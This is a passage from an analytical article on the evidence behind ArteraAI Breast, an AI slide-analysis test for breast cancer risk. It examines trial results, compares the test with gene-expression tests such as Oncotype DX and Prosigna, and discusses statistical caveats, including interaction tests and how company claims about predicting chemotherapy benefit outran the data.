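Artera's developers did this with women from NSABP B-14, the 1980s tamoxifen trial, and NSABP B-39, a later trial comparing whole-breast with partial-breast radiotherapy. Their clinical model used age, tumour size and lymph node status. They presented the results, which are for the raw score and not the cut-off, at the San Antonio Breast Cancer Symposium in December 2025.

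| | NSABP B-14 | NSABP B-39 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,188 | 1,198 |
| Median follow-up | 17.6 years | 9.4 years |
| Ten-year AUC, clinical model | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) | 0.69 (0.60–0.79) |
| Ten-year AUC, Artera's model | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.72 (0.59–0.82) |
| Hazard ratio for Artera's score | 2.06 (1.81–2.35) | 2.31 (1.63–3.28) |
| The same, adjusted for age, tumour size and nodes | 1.94 (1.68–2.25) | 2.06 (1.36–3.11) |

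An AUC just above 0.7 is respectable for breast cancer. Wu and colleagues note that most clinical and gene-based tools have a C-index, a similar measure, below 0.7.

A rough calculation can turn the difference into numbers of patients, assuming that one woman in ten will develop distant metastasis and that each model labels the top-scoring 35% as High. With the B-14 figures, the clinical model's High group would include 54 of every 100 women whose cancer later spreads, and Artera's would include 62. A group of the same size chosen at random would include 35. With the B-39 figures, the clinical model's group would include about 60 and Artera's about 64.

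The two intervals in B-14 overlap slightly, but the gain could still be real, because both models ranked the same women and an unusual group would tend to raise or lower both AUCs together. The developers gave no interval for the difference between the AUCs. The adjusted hazard ratio is better evidence that the gain is real, because the lower end of its interval, 1.68, is well above 1.

The AUC intervals in B-39 are too wide to estimate the size of the gain with much precision. The widths of the hazard ratio intervals suggest that only about 30 women in B-39 had metastases, compared with more than 200 in B-14. More than half of the B-39 women also had less than ten years of follow-up.

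B-14 is the more precise trial but the less relevant one, and there are two reasons to think it makes the image look more useful than it would be today. The first is that only 19 of the 3,830 B-14 patients with slide images had any affected nodes, according to the FDA, so the clinical model effectively relied on just age and tumour size. In B-39, where about 15% of patients had affected nodes, the clinical model did better and the image added half as much. That difference could be due to chance, but it is in the expected direction.

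The other reason is that perhaps one in ten of the B-14 women had a HER2-positive cancer that was not identified as such. Those tumours tend to look more aggressive under the microscope, so some of the software's advantage may have come from recognising them. That part of the advantage would not help a doctor who already has the HER2 result.

B-39 is also an imperfect guide, because it included only tumours up to 3 centimetres, whereas the largest in the FDA study measured 12.5 centimetres. Size predicts more when tumours vary more in size, so a clinical model would probably be harder to outperform in a group with a wider range.

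### Why the hazard ratio barely moved

The hazard ratios look more impressive than the AUCs. They are presumably for a rise of one standard deviation in the score, which is how the developers reported an earlier model. Among women in B-14, a score one standard deviation higher went with about twice the rate of metastasis before adjustment (a hazard ratio of 2.06). Adjustment, which in effect compares women of the same age, tumour size and node status, lowered the ratio only to 1.94. That small drop does not by itself show that nearly all of the score's value comes from the image.

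A hazard ratio per point that stays the same among women with identical clinical facts doesn't show how much the image adds. For example, if a score were the sum of clinical points and image points, and each point raised the rate of metastasis by 2%, the hazard ratio across all patients would be 1.02 per point. It would also be 1.02 among women with identical clinical facts, whose scores could differ only because of the image. This would be true even if the clinical points ran from 0 to 50 and the image points only from 0 to 5.

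The adjusted hazard ratio measures how much the risk of spread changes with each point of the image score when the clinical facts are the same. How much the score improves the ranking of patients also depends on how much their image scores differ. A score can easily stay significant after adjustment, with a hazard ratio that hardly changes, and still rank patients only a little better than the clinical facts do.

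A gain of 0.06 in AUC is not trivial, because combining two predictors raises the AUC less than one might expect. If two unrelated predictors each have an AUC of 0.65 and roughly bell-shaped distributions, the best combination of them reaches only about 0.71. The B-14 result is therefore about what we would see if the slide were as informative as age and tumour size together. For B-39, the same calculation gives the image alone an AUC of around 0.62, compared with 0.69 for the clinical facts.

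This assumes that Artera's model and the clinical model use the clinical facts equally well, which may not be true. For example, a flexible model might capture a risk that is high in young women, falls in middle age and rises again later, while a simple formula would miss it. Some of the apparent gain would then come from better use of age, not from the image. The developers haven't said what form their clinical model took or which patients they fitted it to.

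Kates-Harbeck and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by testing the image part of the score separately. They used the earlier research model and the 40% of their German trial patients who were not used to develop it. The hazard ratio for distant recurrence was 1.6 (1.3–1.9) per standard deviation for the image alone and 2.3 (2.0–2.8) for the image and clinical facts together. A ratio of 1.6 corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.63, close to the estimates above. The model and the patients were different, so the agreement may be partly luck, but it makes a moderate contribution from the image more believable.

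### Women who had endocrine therapy alone

Artera's other large test of the model used data from the Austrian trial ABCSG-8, which enrolled postmenopausal women between 1996 and 2004 and compared staying on tamoxifen with switching to anastrozole, an aromatase inhibitor. None of the women had chemotherapy. The analysis covered 2,109 of them, all with oestrogen receptor-positive, HER2-negative cancer. Their data were not used to build the model or choose its cut-offs.

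In an analysis that used the original three groups, Artera reported that about 95% of the Low group, 89% of the Intermediate group and 77% of the High group were free of distant metastasis at ten years. Compared with the Low group, the rate of metastasis was 2.19 times as high in the Intermediate group (1.34–3.57) and 4.45 times as high in the High group (3.19–6.19).

The score, the risk groups and the image part on its own all remained statistically significant after adjustment for age, tumour size and node status, with p-values below 0.001. The result for the image part is probably the most direct evidence that the slide contributes something, since that part uses no clinical facts. But a p-value only measures how surprising a result would be if the image contributed nothing, and with 2,109 women even a fairly small contribution could produce a very low p-value.

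The Low group's ten-year risk of metastasis in ABCSG-8 was 5.3%, nearly twice the 2.8% in the FDA study. Older treatment and chance may again explain some of the difference, but the risk in this large group was noticeably higher than the 2.1% or 3.5% now on a Low report.

ABCSG-8 is also slightly less independent than a trial from a new country would be. The same Austrian research group ran ABCSG-6, one of the four training trials, and many of the same hospitals probably took part in both, so the model may have already learned how their slides tend to look. This matters less now that the software has also separated risk groups among the American patients in the FDA study.

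A third trial, SWOG S8814, extends the finding to postmenopausal women with affected nodes. In The Pathologist's *ASCO 2026* (2026), Corey Speers, a radiation oncologist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, reports that the score predicted disease-free and overall survival after adjustment for the same three factors. Ten-year disease-free survival was 74% in the Low group and 50% in everyone else. These figures can't be compared with the metastasis rates from the other trials, because disease-free survival also counts events such as a recurrence in the breast or a death from another cause.

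### The missing comparison with grade

None of these adjustments includes tumour grade, which is on nearly every pathology report. Pathologists judge grade from the same kind of slide that the software analyses, by looking at how much of the tumour still forms gland-like tubes, how irregular the nuclei are, and how many cells are dividing. If the network has mostly learned to recognise those features, the image adds a lot to age, tumour size and nodes but much less to what the doctor already knows from the pathology report.

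The same is true of Ki-67, a protein found in dividing cells. Many laboratories stain for it and report the percentage of cancer cells that contain it. PREDICT, a free online calculator developed in Britain, already combines grade and Ki-67 with age, tumour size and node status. It would be a natural rival to Artera's test, although it estimates survival rather than metastasis.

No published study appears to compare the test with PREDICT or any other clinical model that includes grade or Ki-67. The B-14 data include no grades, so they couldn't be used for such a comparison. In B-39, grade is missing for only 22 of the 1,747 patients with slide images, so a comparison was possible, but the result would have been imprecise because there were so few metastases. The FDA study also had grades for 1,072 of its 1,271 patients, but the FDA gives no results by grade.

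Such comparisons are feasible. ESMO Daily Reporter's *AI-driven multimodal strategy improves risk stratification in early breast cancer* describes how the developers of a different AI model tested it against RSClin, a formula that combines the Recurrence Score with age, tumour size and grade.

Artera says that its test performed robustly in ABCSG-8 across tumour grades and proliferation markers. The score was significantly associated with metastasis among grade 1 tumours, among grade 2 tumours, and in each of three bands of Ki-67. But these analyses used the full score, which includes tumour size and node status. Large tumours and affected nodes raise the risk whatever the grade, so the score could have been associated with metastasis within each grade even if the image had added no information beyond grade.

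The earlier German study is more informative here, because Kates-Harbeck and colleagues found that the image part alone predicted recurrence almost as well among tumours of the same grade as among all patients. This was a fairly demanding comparison, since the grades came from central review, which is usually more consistent than grading by each local hospital. But the study didn't include Ki-67 in this comparison, and it tested a research model that may differ a good deal from the cleared one.

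Some evidence also comes from a gene-activity test, the Recurrence Score, which partly reflects how fast cells are dividing. AJMC's *AI Model Challenges Genomic Classifiers in Early Breast Cancer Risk Stratification* (2026) reports that Artera's score separated patients whose Recurrence Scores fell in the same middle range. This was again the full score, so tumour size and nodes may explain some of the separation.

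Software that only measured grade more finely would still have some value. Pouplier, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validation of a deep learning-based AI model for breast cancer risk stratification* that the three-level system leaves an intermediate group, grade 2. More than half of the graded tumours in the FDA study were grade 2, and a finer measure could help those patients. But a hospital deciding whether to pay for the software would want to know how much better it predicts than the existing grade.

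As of early December 2026, the B-14, B-39 and ABCSG-8 results seem to have appeared only as conference abstracts. A full journal paper could give the details of the clinical model, the AUC of the image alone and a comparison that includes grade. The Austrian group is supplying ABCSG-8 slides to another company, Spotlight Medical, and will itself compare that company's AI scores with the women's outcomes, according to a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2026). The main data should be complete in March 2027 and would allow a comparison of two AI tests and a good clinical model on many of the same women.

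## How does the test compare with gene-expression tests?

Unlike ArteraAI Breast, Oncotype DX and Prosigna, two of the main gene-expression tests for these patients, are supported by large trials in which their results decided who got chemotherapy. The main direct comparison between Artera's test and Oncotype DX covers just over 300 patients. It favours Artera's test but is probably based on about a dozen metastases.

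### What the gene tests measure

A cell makes RNA copies of the genes it is using, so the amount of RNA from a gene indicates how active that gene is. For a gene-expression test, the hospital sends a small portion of the preserved tumour to a specialised laboratory, which extracts the RNA, measures how much comes from each of the chosen genes and puts the results into a formula, as MyPathologyReport's *Genomic Testing in Breast Cancer (Oncotype DX, Prosigna, MammaPrint)* explains.

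In Oncotype DX, high activity in genes for cell division raises the Recurrence Score, and high activity in genes that respond to oestrogen lowers it. Prosigna measures 50 genes to assign the tumour to a molecular subtype and estimate the risk that the cancer will return, according to UBC News' *Genomic test co-invented by UBC researchers can help millions of breast cancer* (2026). Prosigna's risk-of-recurrence (ROR) score also accounts for tumour size. The Recurrence Score uses no clinical information, which matters when researchers compare it with Artera's score.

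Gene-expression tests and slides provide some of the same information. A tumour with many dividing cells looks different under the microscope and also has more RNA from cell-division genes. But RNA can reveal activity that has no visible effect, and grinding up tissue to extract RNA destroys the arrangement of the cells, which a slide preserves.

### TAILORx

TAILORx, which began in 2006, enrolled 10,273 patients with HR-positive, HER2-negative breast cancer that had not spread to the lymph nodes. According to JNCCN 360, patients with a Recurrence Score of 10 or below had endocrine therapy alone, and those with a score of 26 or above also had chemotherapy. The trial randomly assigned patients with scores of 11 to 25 to endocrine therapy with or without chemotherapy.

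In the trial's main results, published in 2018, about 5% of the randomised patients had a distant recurrence within nine years, whether or not they had chemotherapy. Among those who scored 10 or below, about 3% did. Doctors could therefore tell most women with a score up to 25 that chemotherapy would do little for them. However, women aged 50 or under with scores of 16 to 25 did somewhat better with chemotherapy. Chemotherapy often stops the ovaries from working, which lowers oestrogen, and drugs can do the same with fewer side effects. TAILORx couldn't show how much of the younger women's benefit came from lower oestrogen.

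### OPTIMA

OPTIMA, a trial of Prosigna, reported its first results at the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) meeting in May 2026. It enrolled 4,429 patients aged 40 or over, mostly with more advanced cancers than those in TAILORx. According to CancerNetwork's *Prosigna-Guided Adjuvant Therapy Shows Noninferiority in ER+/HER2– Breast Cancer* (2026), 73% had one to three affected lymph nodes and 19% had four to nine. Patients with no affected nodes could join only if their tumour was at least 30 millimetres across. In Artera's FDA study, 84% of patients had no affected nodes and the median tumour was 13 millimetres.

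The trial randomly divided the patients into two groups. The control group was to have chemotherapy followed by endocrine therapy. In the other group, treatment depended on Prosigna's ROR score. Patients who scored above 60 had the same treatment as the control group, and the 68% who scored 60 or below had endocrine therapy alone. Premenopausal women also took drugs to suppress their ovaries for at least three years, unless chemotherapy had already shut them down. In *The Use of Genomic Assays to Guide Chemotherapy in Breast Cancer* (2026), Kalinsky, an oncologist at Emory University, calls this an important advance because few premenopausal women in RxPONDER, an earlier trial of Oncotype DX, took such drugs.

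OPTIMA was a **non-inferiority** trial. It was designed to show that using Prosigna to decide who gets chemotherapy is no more than three percentage points worse at five years than giving it to everyone, a margin fixed in advance. The outcome was invasive breast cancer-free survival, the share of patients who are alive without a recurrence or a new invasive breast cancer. The main analysis counted only patients who were treated according to the plan. This is the stricter choice in a non-inferiority trial, because patients who don't follow their assigned treatment make the two groups look more alike.

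| Five-year result | Chemotherapy for all | Prosigna-directed | Hazard ratio (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive breast cancer-free survival, all patients | 91.8% | 90.3% | 1.03 (0.85–1.25) |
| The same, ROR score of 60 or below | 94.8% | 93.6% | 1.06 (0.80–1.40) |
| Free of distant recurrence, all patients | 94.1% | 93.3% | 1.04 (0.83–1.30) |
| The same, ROR score of 60 or below | 97.0% | 96.0% | 1.17 (0.82–1.66) |

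The trial met its margin. The second row is more informative because it leaves out patients with high scores, who had chemotherapy in both groups and would dilute any difference. Among patients with low scores, results differed by 1.2 points between the 1,421 who went without chemotherapy and the 1,358 who had it.

A hazard ratio of 1.03 implies a gap of only about a quarter of a point, smaller than the 1.5 points in the first row. The ratio is probably the better guide, because it uses everyone's follow-up, while the five-year percentages depend heavily on the minority of patients followed for five years. Even the top of the ratio's confidence interval corresponds to a loss of about two points. Robert Stein, who led the trial, says in The ASCO Post's *Phase III OPTIMA Trial* that chemotherapy would prevent at most two recurrences for every 100 people treated.

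Chemotherapy may still work on low-scoring tumours. If it cut recurrences by a quarter, going without it would have a hazard ratio of about 1.33, which is within the interval for low scorers, since that runs up to 1.40. OPTIMA established that these patients have so few recurrences in the first five years that even a normal proportional benefit would help very few of them. A purely prognostic test could succeed in a trial like this if it picked out patients whose risk was low enough.

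The trial's main weakness is its short median follow-up of four years, because about half of recurrences in this disease come after year five. Stein replies that most of chemotherapy's effect on recurrence appears in the first five years, and Kalinsky agrees. The results for smaller groups are imprecise. For low scorers with four to nine affected nodes, the hazard ratio was 1.19, with an interval from 0.62 to 2.29, and Kalinsky notes that this group had fewer than 40 recurrences or other events. About 90% of the patients were White. The investigators also designed the trial before CDK4/6 inhibitors became available as adjuvant therapy.

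### No such trial for Artera

No published or announced trial appears to use Artera's breast score to decide patients' treatment. Artera (2026) listed two breast cancer studies for the ASCO meeting, and both applied the software to slides from patients who had already been treated. Kalinsky describes ongoing trials built around Oncotype DX and the 70-gene test MammaPrint, but mentions none built around Artera's test.

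A Low result from Artera's test might well pass a trial like OPTIMA, at least in patients with clear nodes, since their risk seems low. The outcome is harder to guess for the patients OPTIMA enrolled, because about a fifth of them had too many affected nodes for the FDA's indication, and the FDA reported no separate results for the 207 node-positive patients in Artera's study.

Even a successful trial may not change practice quickly. Jame Abraham, a breast cancer specialist at the Cleveland Clinic, told The ASCO Post that the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network's guidelines recommend Oncotype DX over Prosigna, so many doctors don't know Prosigna well. He also said that nobody has worked out how Prosigna's ROR score corresponds to Oncotype DX's Recurrence Score.

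Kalinsky thinks OPTIMA should prompt a review of the guidelines. His own hospital has already switched to Prosigna for premenopausal women over 40 with one to three affected nodes. It still uses Oncotype DX for postmenopausal women with up to three affected nodes, because the trials behind that test have longer follow-up.

### The same patients, two tests

At the same ASCO meeting, Nancy Lin, an oncologist at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, presented a comparison of Artera's score with the Recurrence Score. The patients had early HR-positive, HER2-negative cancer with clear lymph nodes, and most of those with Recurrence Scores up to 25 had no chemotherapy. Lin gave the figures in interviews with The Pathologist and AJMC:

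| Recurrence Score | Artera result | Share of patients with that Recurrence Score | Distant metastasis within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | Low | 84% | 0% |
| 0 to 10 | High | 16% | 20% |
| 11 to 25 | Low | 66% | 2.6% |
| 11 to 25 | High | 34% | 11.4% |

Taken at face value, these results show large differences in risk among patients whom Oncotype DX groups together. It puts everyone in the first two rows in its safest group, yet a fifth of those whom Artera's test rated High would develop metastases. In the middle range, patients rated High had more than four times the risk of those rated Low. Lin concludes that Artera's test adds prognostic information to the Recurrence Score.

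The overall rates are believable. Weighting each row by its share of patients gives an average ten-year risk of about 3% for scores of 0 to 10 and 5.6% for scores of 11 to 25, close to the nine-year rates TAILORx found in thousands of patients. So the hospitals' records probably didn't miss many metastases, at least in these groups. It's harder to tell whether Artera's test really divided the patients so well.

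### How many people are behind the 20%

Lin says the cohort had "over 300" patients, but neither interview gives the number of metastases. A rough estimate is possible from TAILORx, in which about 17% of patients scored 0 to 10. In a cohort of 300, that would be about 50 patients, only eight of whom would have had a High result from Artera's test. At a 20% risk, one or two of those eight would have had a metastasis.

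If two of the 50 patients had metastases and Artera's score had nothing to do with who got them, both would be among the eight High patients about once in 44 tries. If only one patient had a metastasis, that patient would be in the High group about one time in six. Finding both metastases in the High group would therefore be decent evidence that the test adds something, but finding a single one there would be hardly any. In either case, the 20% is too imprecise to quote to a patient. With two metastases among ten people, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 56%.

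The 0% needs similar caution. If none of about 42 patients had a metastasis, the true risk could still be as high as 7%.

The table also shows that, among patients with a High result from Artera's test, those with lower Recurrence Scores unexpectedly did worse (20% against 11.4%). There is no obvious biological reason for this, and chance is a much more likely explanation.

The middle range is better evidence, because it would have included about 70 High patients and 135 Low ones. With complete follow-up, the percentages would amount to about eight metastases in the High group and three or four in the Low group. That difference is unlikely to be chance alone, but moving two or three patients from one group to the other would change it considerably, and if follow-up was incomplete, there would have been fewer metastases than this.

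The 84% agreement between the tests on low-risk patients, which Artera describes as "strong concordance", is less impressive than it sounds. Artera's test also rated 66% of the patients in the middle range Low, so a test unrelated to the Recurrence Score would still have agreed with it about two-thirds of the time. Weak agreement isn't a fault, though, because two tests that always agreed would add nothing to each other.

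### Whether the slide is what adds the information

Some of the separation in Lin's table must come from age and tumour size, which the Recurrence Score leaves out. A woman with a Recurrence Score of 8 and a 4-centimetre tumour has a higher risk than a woman with the same score and a 1-centimetre tumour, and a doctor can tell this without software. Node status can't have contributed, because none of the patients had cancer in their lymph nodes.

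Doctors can already combine such facts with the Recurrence Score using RSClin, the formula from Sparano, Crager and colleagues' *Development and Validation of a Tool Integrating the 21-Gene Recurrence Score* (2020). *Clinical and Genomic Risk for Late Breast Cancer Recurrence and Survival* describes an update that draws on 10,004 women from three trials and adds longer follow-up from TAILORx. Comparing Artera's test with RSClin would have been fairer than comparing it with the Recurrence Score alone. If, among patients with the same RSClin risk, those Artera's test rated High still did worse than those it rated Low, the image would be the likely reason.

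There is reason to expect some gain, because the Recurrence Score predicts late recurrence poorly. It does much better in the early years, with a C-index of 0.738 for distant recurrence in TAILORx samples, according to The ASCO Post's *Can Multimodal AI Models Predict Distant Recurrence Risk*. In the FDA study, Artera's test still separated patients by risk after year five, though less sharply than before. A different AI model, which combines slide images with clinical facts and the Recurrence Score, outperformed RSClin in TAILORx samples, according to ESMO Daily Reporter. So slides can probably add something to a gene test, but it is still unclear how much Artera's software extracts from them.

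Treatment could also have distorted the comparison. The patients' doctors presumably knew the Recurrence Scores, since hospitals order that test to guide treatment. They may have given chemotherapy to the patients in the middle range who worried them most, which would have lowered the risk in whichever group those patients fell into. A doctor reassured by a score of 6 may also have been more willing to let a patient stop endocrine therapy early. Lin's interviews don't break down the results by treatment.

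The patients were probably not typical either. Doctors tend to order Oncotype DX when they are unsure about chemotherapy, so women with very small tumours, or with a clear need for chemotherapy, are less likely to appear in such a cohort. The two studies may also share some patients, which would make Lin's results a less independent check. The FDA doesn't name the three American sites in its own study, so this possibility can't be ruled out.

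### The authors' ties to Artera

Nine of the abstract's 14 authors declared ties to Artera, and five of them are employees, according to the disclosures for ASCO's *Prognostic performance of a multimodal artificial intelligence histopathology-based tool*. Lin owns stock in the company and advises it. The first author, Shayna Showalter, reported consulting for Artera and receiving research funding from it. Showalter also disclosed an immediate family member's employment, leadership role and stock at Artera.

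Company involvement is normal in this field and doesn't make the figures wrong. Veracyte, which sells Prosigna, gave OPTIMA some funding and testing support, according to The ASCO Post's *Phase III Trial Shows Noninferiority for Test-Guided Chemotherapy Decisions*. But University College London sponsored OPTIMA, a British public body helped fund it, and the investigators fixed the margin before they saw the results. Researchers reviewing old records have more freedom to choose the hospitals, patients and comparisons. Lin's team did limit one of these choices by using the score ranges from TAILORx, and Artera had locked the algorithm beforehand.

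Artera's test probably adds some information to the Recurrence Score, but the true differences are probably smaller than those in the table, because dramatic results from small studies usually shrink when the studies are repeated.

A patient may still have a Recurrence Score of 8 and a High result from Artera's test. Lin suggests considering longer endocrine therapy or chemotherapy after a High result. Longer endocrine therapy seems easier to justify, because a low Recurrence Score usually goes with a slow-growing tumour that depends on oestrogen. Nobody with such a score received chemotherapy in TAILORx, so the trial provides no evidence that a higher-risk subset would benefit from it.

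### Price, waiting time and tissue

Lin told AJMC that gene-expression tests are expensive, slow and use up tissue, and that Artera's test could reduce all three problems, but the interview includes no figures. According to The ASCO Post's *AI Model for Predicting Oncotype DX 21-Gene Recurrence Score*, Shamai and colleagues, who built an AI model that predicts the Recurrence Score from slides, also write that cost and logistics keep gene tests from many patients.

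Oncotype DX has a list price of about $4,600 in the United States. For years, Medicare's laboratory fee schedule has listed $3,873 for it and about $2,510 for Prosigna. Artera hasn't published a price for the breast software, so the company's claim that it is cheaper is plausible but unconfirmed. Judging by Medicare's prices for other slide analyses, roughly $350 to $750, the saving on each test could be large. A hospital that doesn't yet scan its slides would also have to buy a scanner and pay someone to run it.

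AusDoc's *AI predicts breast cancer recurrence risk in patients better than genomics* gives a waiting time of 10 to 30 days for Oncotype DX and less than an hour for an AI test from a developer other than Artera. This comparison overstates the AI test's advantage, because the hour covers only producing the prediction, while the 10 to 30 days cover the whole wait. Some American clinics get Oncotype DX results in about a week. Artera's cleared software can give same-day results in a laboratory that already scans all its slides, and a few days seems realistic elsewhere. Chemotherapy usually starts several weeks after surgery, so the shorter wait will more often spare patients anxiety than change their treatment.

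Sparing tissue is the best documented of the three advantages, because it follows from how the tests work. It matters most when the tumour is tiny or the hospital wants to keep tissue for other tests. With a tumour of ordinary size, there is usually plenty of tissue left.

Whether Artera's test saves money overall depends on whether it replaces the gene test. Suppose Artera's test costs $750 and Oncotype DX costs $3,873. Testing 100 patients with Oncotype DX alone would cost about $387,000. If doctors used Artera's test first and ordered Oncotype DX only for the 35 or so patients with a High result, the total would fall to about $211,000. If they ordered both tests for everyone, it would rise to about $462,000.

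Under the cheaper plan, patients rated Low by Artera's test wouldn't get the gene test, so some with a Recurrence Score of 26 or above would never find out. About one in seven TAILORx patients scored that high, and doctors normally recommend chemotherapy to them. Lin's interviews don't cover how many such patients Artera's test rated Low, or how they fared. A hospital would need to know both before using a Low result in place of the gene test.

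## Can the test tell who benefits from chemotherapy?

The evidence for the claim that Artera's score predicts chemotherapy benefit comes from stored slides from two old American trials, NSABP B-20 and SWOG S8814. The score did not predict benefit in B-20 overall, though it seemed to among women aged 50 or over. The researchers have described a promising pattern in S8814 but have not reported the statistic needed to judge it. The FDA cleared ArteraAI Breast for prognosis only, so Artera makes the chemotherapy claim for its laboratory-developed test and its European assay instead.

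### Testing for an interaction

Unlike the FDA study, both trials assigned chemotherapy at random. Within each risk group, the women who had it and the women who didn't should therefore have been alike, apart from chance differences. The software didn't exist at the time, so its scores couldn't have influenced treatment.

The tempting way to analyse such a trial is to take each risk group separately and see where chemotherapy made a statistically significant difference. This can easily mislead, as an invented trial shows:

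| Test result | Cancer spreads, without the drug | With the drug | Relative reduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 of 300 | 40 of 300 | One third | 0.03 |
| Low | 15 of 300 | 10 of 300 | One third | 0.3 |

The drug works equally well in both groups. The benefit is statistically significant only among High patients because more of their cancers spread, which makes the benefit easier to detect. A company could accurately report "a significant benefit in High patients and no significant benefit in Low patients", and many readers would wrongly conclude that the test predicts who benefits from the drug.

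An **interaction test** avoids the error by comparing the two effects with each other. It gives the probability that the groups' relative reductions would differ by at least as much as observed if the true reduction were the same in both. In the invented trial, the two relative reductions are identical, so there is no evidence of an interaction.

Interaction tests need a lot of patients. If a trial is just large enough to detect a drug's average effect, it would have to be about four times as large to detect a difference of the same size between the drug's effects in two equal halves of its patients. A non-significant interaction is therefore only weak evidence that a test doesn't predict benefit. Researchers who run interaction tests in several subgroups may also find a significant result by luck.

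### NSABP B-20

B-20 enrolled about 2,300 women with receptor-positive breast cancer and no cancer in their lymph nodes between 1988 and 1993. They took tamoxifen alone, tamoxifen with methotrexate and fluorouracil, or tamoxifen with those two drugs plus cyclophosphamide (CMF). Geyer, Filipits and colleagues ran Artera's model on the available slides and presented the results in San Antonio in December 2025. Artera had not used B-20 to build the model or set its cut-offs.

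The score was prognostic. Compared with the Low group, the rate of distant metastasis was 3.97 times as high in the High group (2.57–6.16) and 2.78 times as high in the Intermediate group (1.47–5.23). But Geyer and colleagues conclude that the model "was not predictive of chemotherapy benefit in the entire population". In the whole trial, they found no significant interaction with chemotherapy, either for the full score or with the patients divided into two groups.

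They then divided the women by age, in what they call an exploratory analysis. At 50 and over, the interaction was significant (p = .01). The ten-year risks of distant metastasis were:

| Result, age 50 and over | Tamoxifen alone | Tamoxifen and CMF | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or Intermediate (32%) | 21% | 10% | 11 points lower |
| Low | 5% | 7% | 2 points higher |

If the results are taken at face value, chemotherapy prevented metastasis in about one in nine of the higher-risk women and did not help the rest. Among 1,000 women like those studied, about 101 would have a metastasis on tamoxifen alone. Giving CMF to all of them would lower that to about 80, while giving it only to the 320 at higher risk would lower it to about 66.

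The Low group's apparent increase in risk with CMF, from 5% to 7%, is probably due to chance, because chemotherapy is very unlikely to cause metastases. But it lowers the p-value for the interaction, which compares that increase with a halving of risk in the other group. If the Low group's risk had been 5% with or without CMF, the p-value would have been about 0.08, by a rough calculation from the published percentages.

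For women under 50, chemotherapy helped in both risk groups, and the interaction between risk group and chemotherapy was not significant. So a younger woman with a Low result might still benefit from chemotherapy, although her risk may be low enough that the benefit would be small.

Comparing a significant interaction in older women with a nonsignificant one in younger women also repeats the earlier error. To show that the score predicts benefit in older women but not in younger women, Geyer and colleagues would have to test whether the interaction itself differs by age, and they report no such test.

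There are, however, good reasons to look at older women separately. If chemotherapy helps younger women partly by shutting down their ovaries, it could do so whether or not the tumour looks aggressive, which would blur any link between score and benefit. Fifty is the usual stand-in for menopause, and TAILORx had found that chemotherapy's effect seemed to differ at that age. Geyer and colleagues report four interaction tests, two in the whole trial and one in each age group. The crudest correction for running four tests multiplies the p-value by four, which gives .04. That is still just significant if no other tests were run.

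HER2 status is another uncertainty. Geyer and colleagues draw conclusions about receptor-positive cancer in general, and B-20, like B-14, may have included some women with unrecognised HER2-positive tumours. These tumours tend to respond well to chemotherapy, so they could account for part of the benefit in the higher-risk group. That part of the benefit wouldn't apply to the patients Artera's test is meant for.

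An analysis of the Recurrence Score in the same trial did exclude tumours presumed to be HER2-positive. *21-Gene assay as predictor of chemotherapy benefit in HER2-negative breast cancer* reports that the benefit of chemotherapy varied significantly with the score across the remaining patients. Among women with scores of 31 or more, about 43% had a distant recurrence within ten years on tamoxifen alone, compared with about 10% with chemotherapy. There was no evidence that chemotherapy helped women with lower scores.

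It is unfair to Artera to compare its result with that one, which looks much stronger. The developers of the Recurrence Score had used data from some of B-20's tamoxifen-only patients to build it, so high scores were bound to fit those women's recurrences unusually well. This would exaggerate chemotherapy's apparent benefit.

### How the exploratory finding became a claim

Artera announced the B-20 results two weeks before the conference, in a press release whose headline said the data demonstrated "Prognostic and Predictive Utility". The release reports that chemotherapy lowered the ten-year risk of metastasis by 52% in high-risk women aged 50 and over and gave low-risk women "no additional benefit". Both statements match the abstract. But the release leaves out that the trial as a whole showed no significant interaction, that the age analysis was exploratory, and that younger women benefited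 from chemotherapy in both risk groups.

The researchers found the pattern in older women after the whole trial showed no significant interaction, but someone who read only the release would reasonably think the trial had confirmed a prediction about that group.

Later accounts have dropped more of the qualifications. Nancy Lin told AJMC that the model "was predictive for chemotherapy benefits in postmenopausal patients" in B-20, though the group was defined by age rather than menopausal status and the result was exploratory. Corey Speers, who presented the S8814 analysis, said in his video for The Pathologist that researchers had validated the model for predicting chemotherapy benefit in B-20's node-negative patients, and he didn't mention age.

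Artera's notes to its sample reports do keep the age limit, but the chemotherapy graph in those reports covers every score. Such a graph requires knowing how the benefit changes along the scale, for example between scores of 35 and 55, and not only that two broad groups responded differently. The B-20 abstract reports no significant interaction for the continuous score in the whole trial, and its percentages for older women are for the two groups only.

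### SWOG S8814

The second trial enrolled women at higher risk. SWOG, an American network that runs publicly funded cancer trials, recruited 1,558 postmenopausal women with receptor-positive cancer and affected lymph nodes between 1989 and 1995. *A Randomized Trial of Adjuvant Chemotherapy and Tamoxifen Timing* (Albain, Barlow and colleagues, 2009) reports the main results for the 1,477 who were eligible. About a quarter took tamoxifen alone. The others also had six cycles of CAF, a combination of cyclophosphamide, doxorubicin and fluorouracil, either before tamoxifen or at the same time.

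On average, chemotherapy improved ten-year disease-free survival from 48% without CAF to 57% with it (hazard ratio 0.76, 0.64–0.91). The benefit seemed to depend on the number of affected lymph nodes. The hazard ratio was 0.63 (0.50–0.79) with four or more affected nodes, but 0.98 (0.75–1.29), or essentially no benefit, with one to three. The interaction was significant (p = 0.015), although Albain and colleagues describe these subgroup analyses as exploratory and unplanned.

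Speers presented Artera's analysis of the trial's slides at ASCO on 1 June 2026, as abstract 107. The team combined the intermediate and high groups into a "non-low" group. Ten-year disease-free survival was 50% in that group and 74% in the Low group. In The Pathologist's video, Speers says that the curves for Low patients with and without chemotherapy overlapped, while in the non-low group chemotherapy reduced the ten-year risk of recurrence or death by 23% in relative terms. Among women with one to three affected nodes, the reduction was 26% in the non-low group, and Low patients had minimal apparent benefit.

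No interaction result for S8814 is available. Speers doesn't give one in that video or in VJOncology's *MMAI model validation for chemotherapy benefit prediction in breast cancer* (2026), and Artera's announcement of the study contains no figures. Confidence intervals for the reductions and the number of patients are also unavailable. The talk may have included an interaction test, but the published descriptions report only a benefit in one group and none visible in the other. As in the invented trial, that isn't enough to show that chemotherapy's effect differs between the groups.

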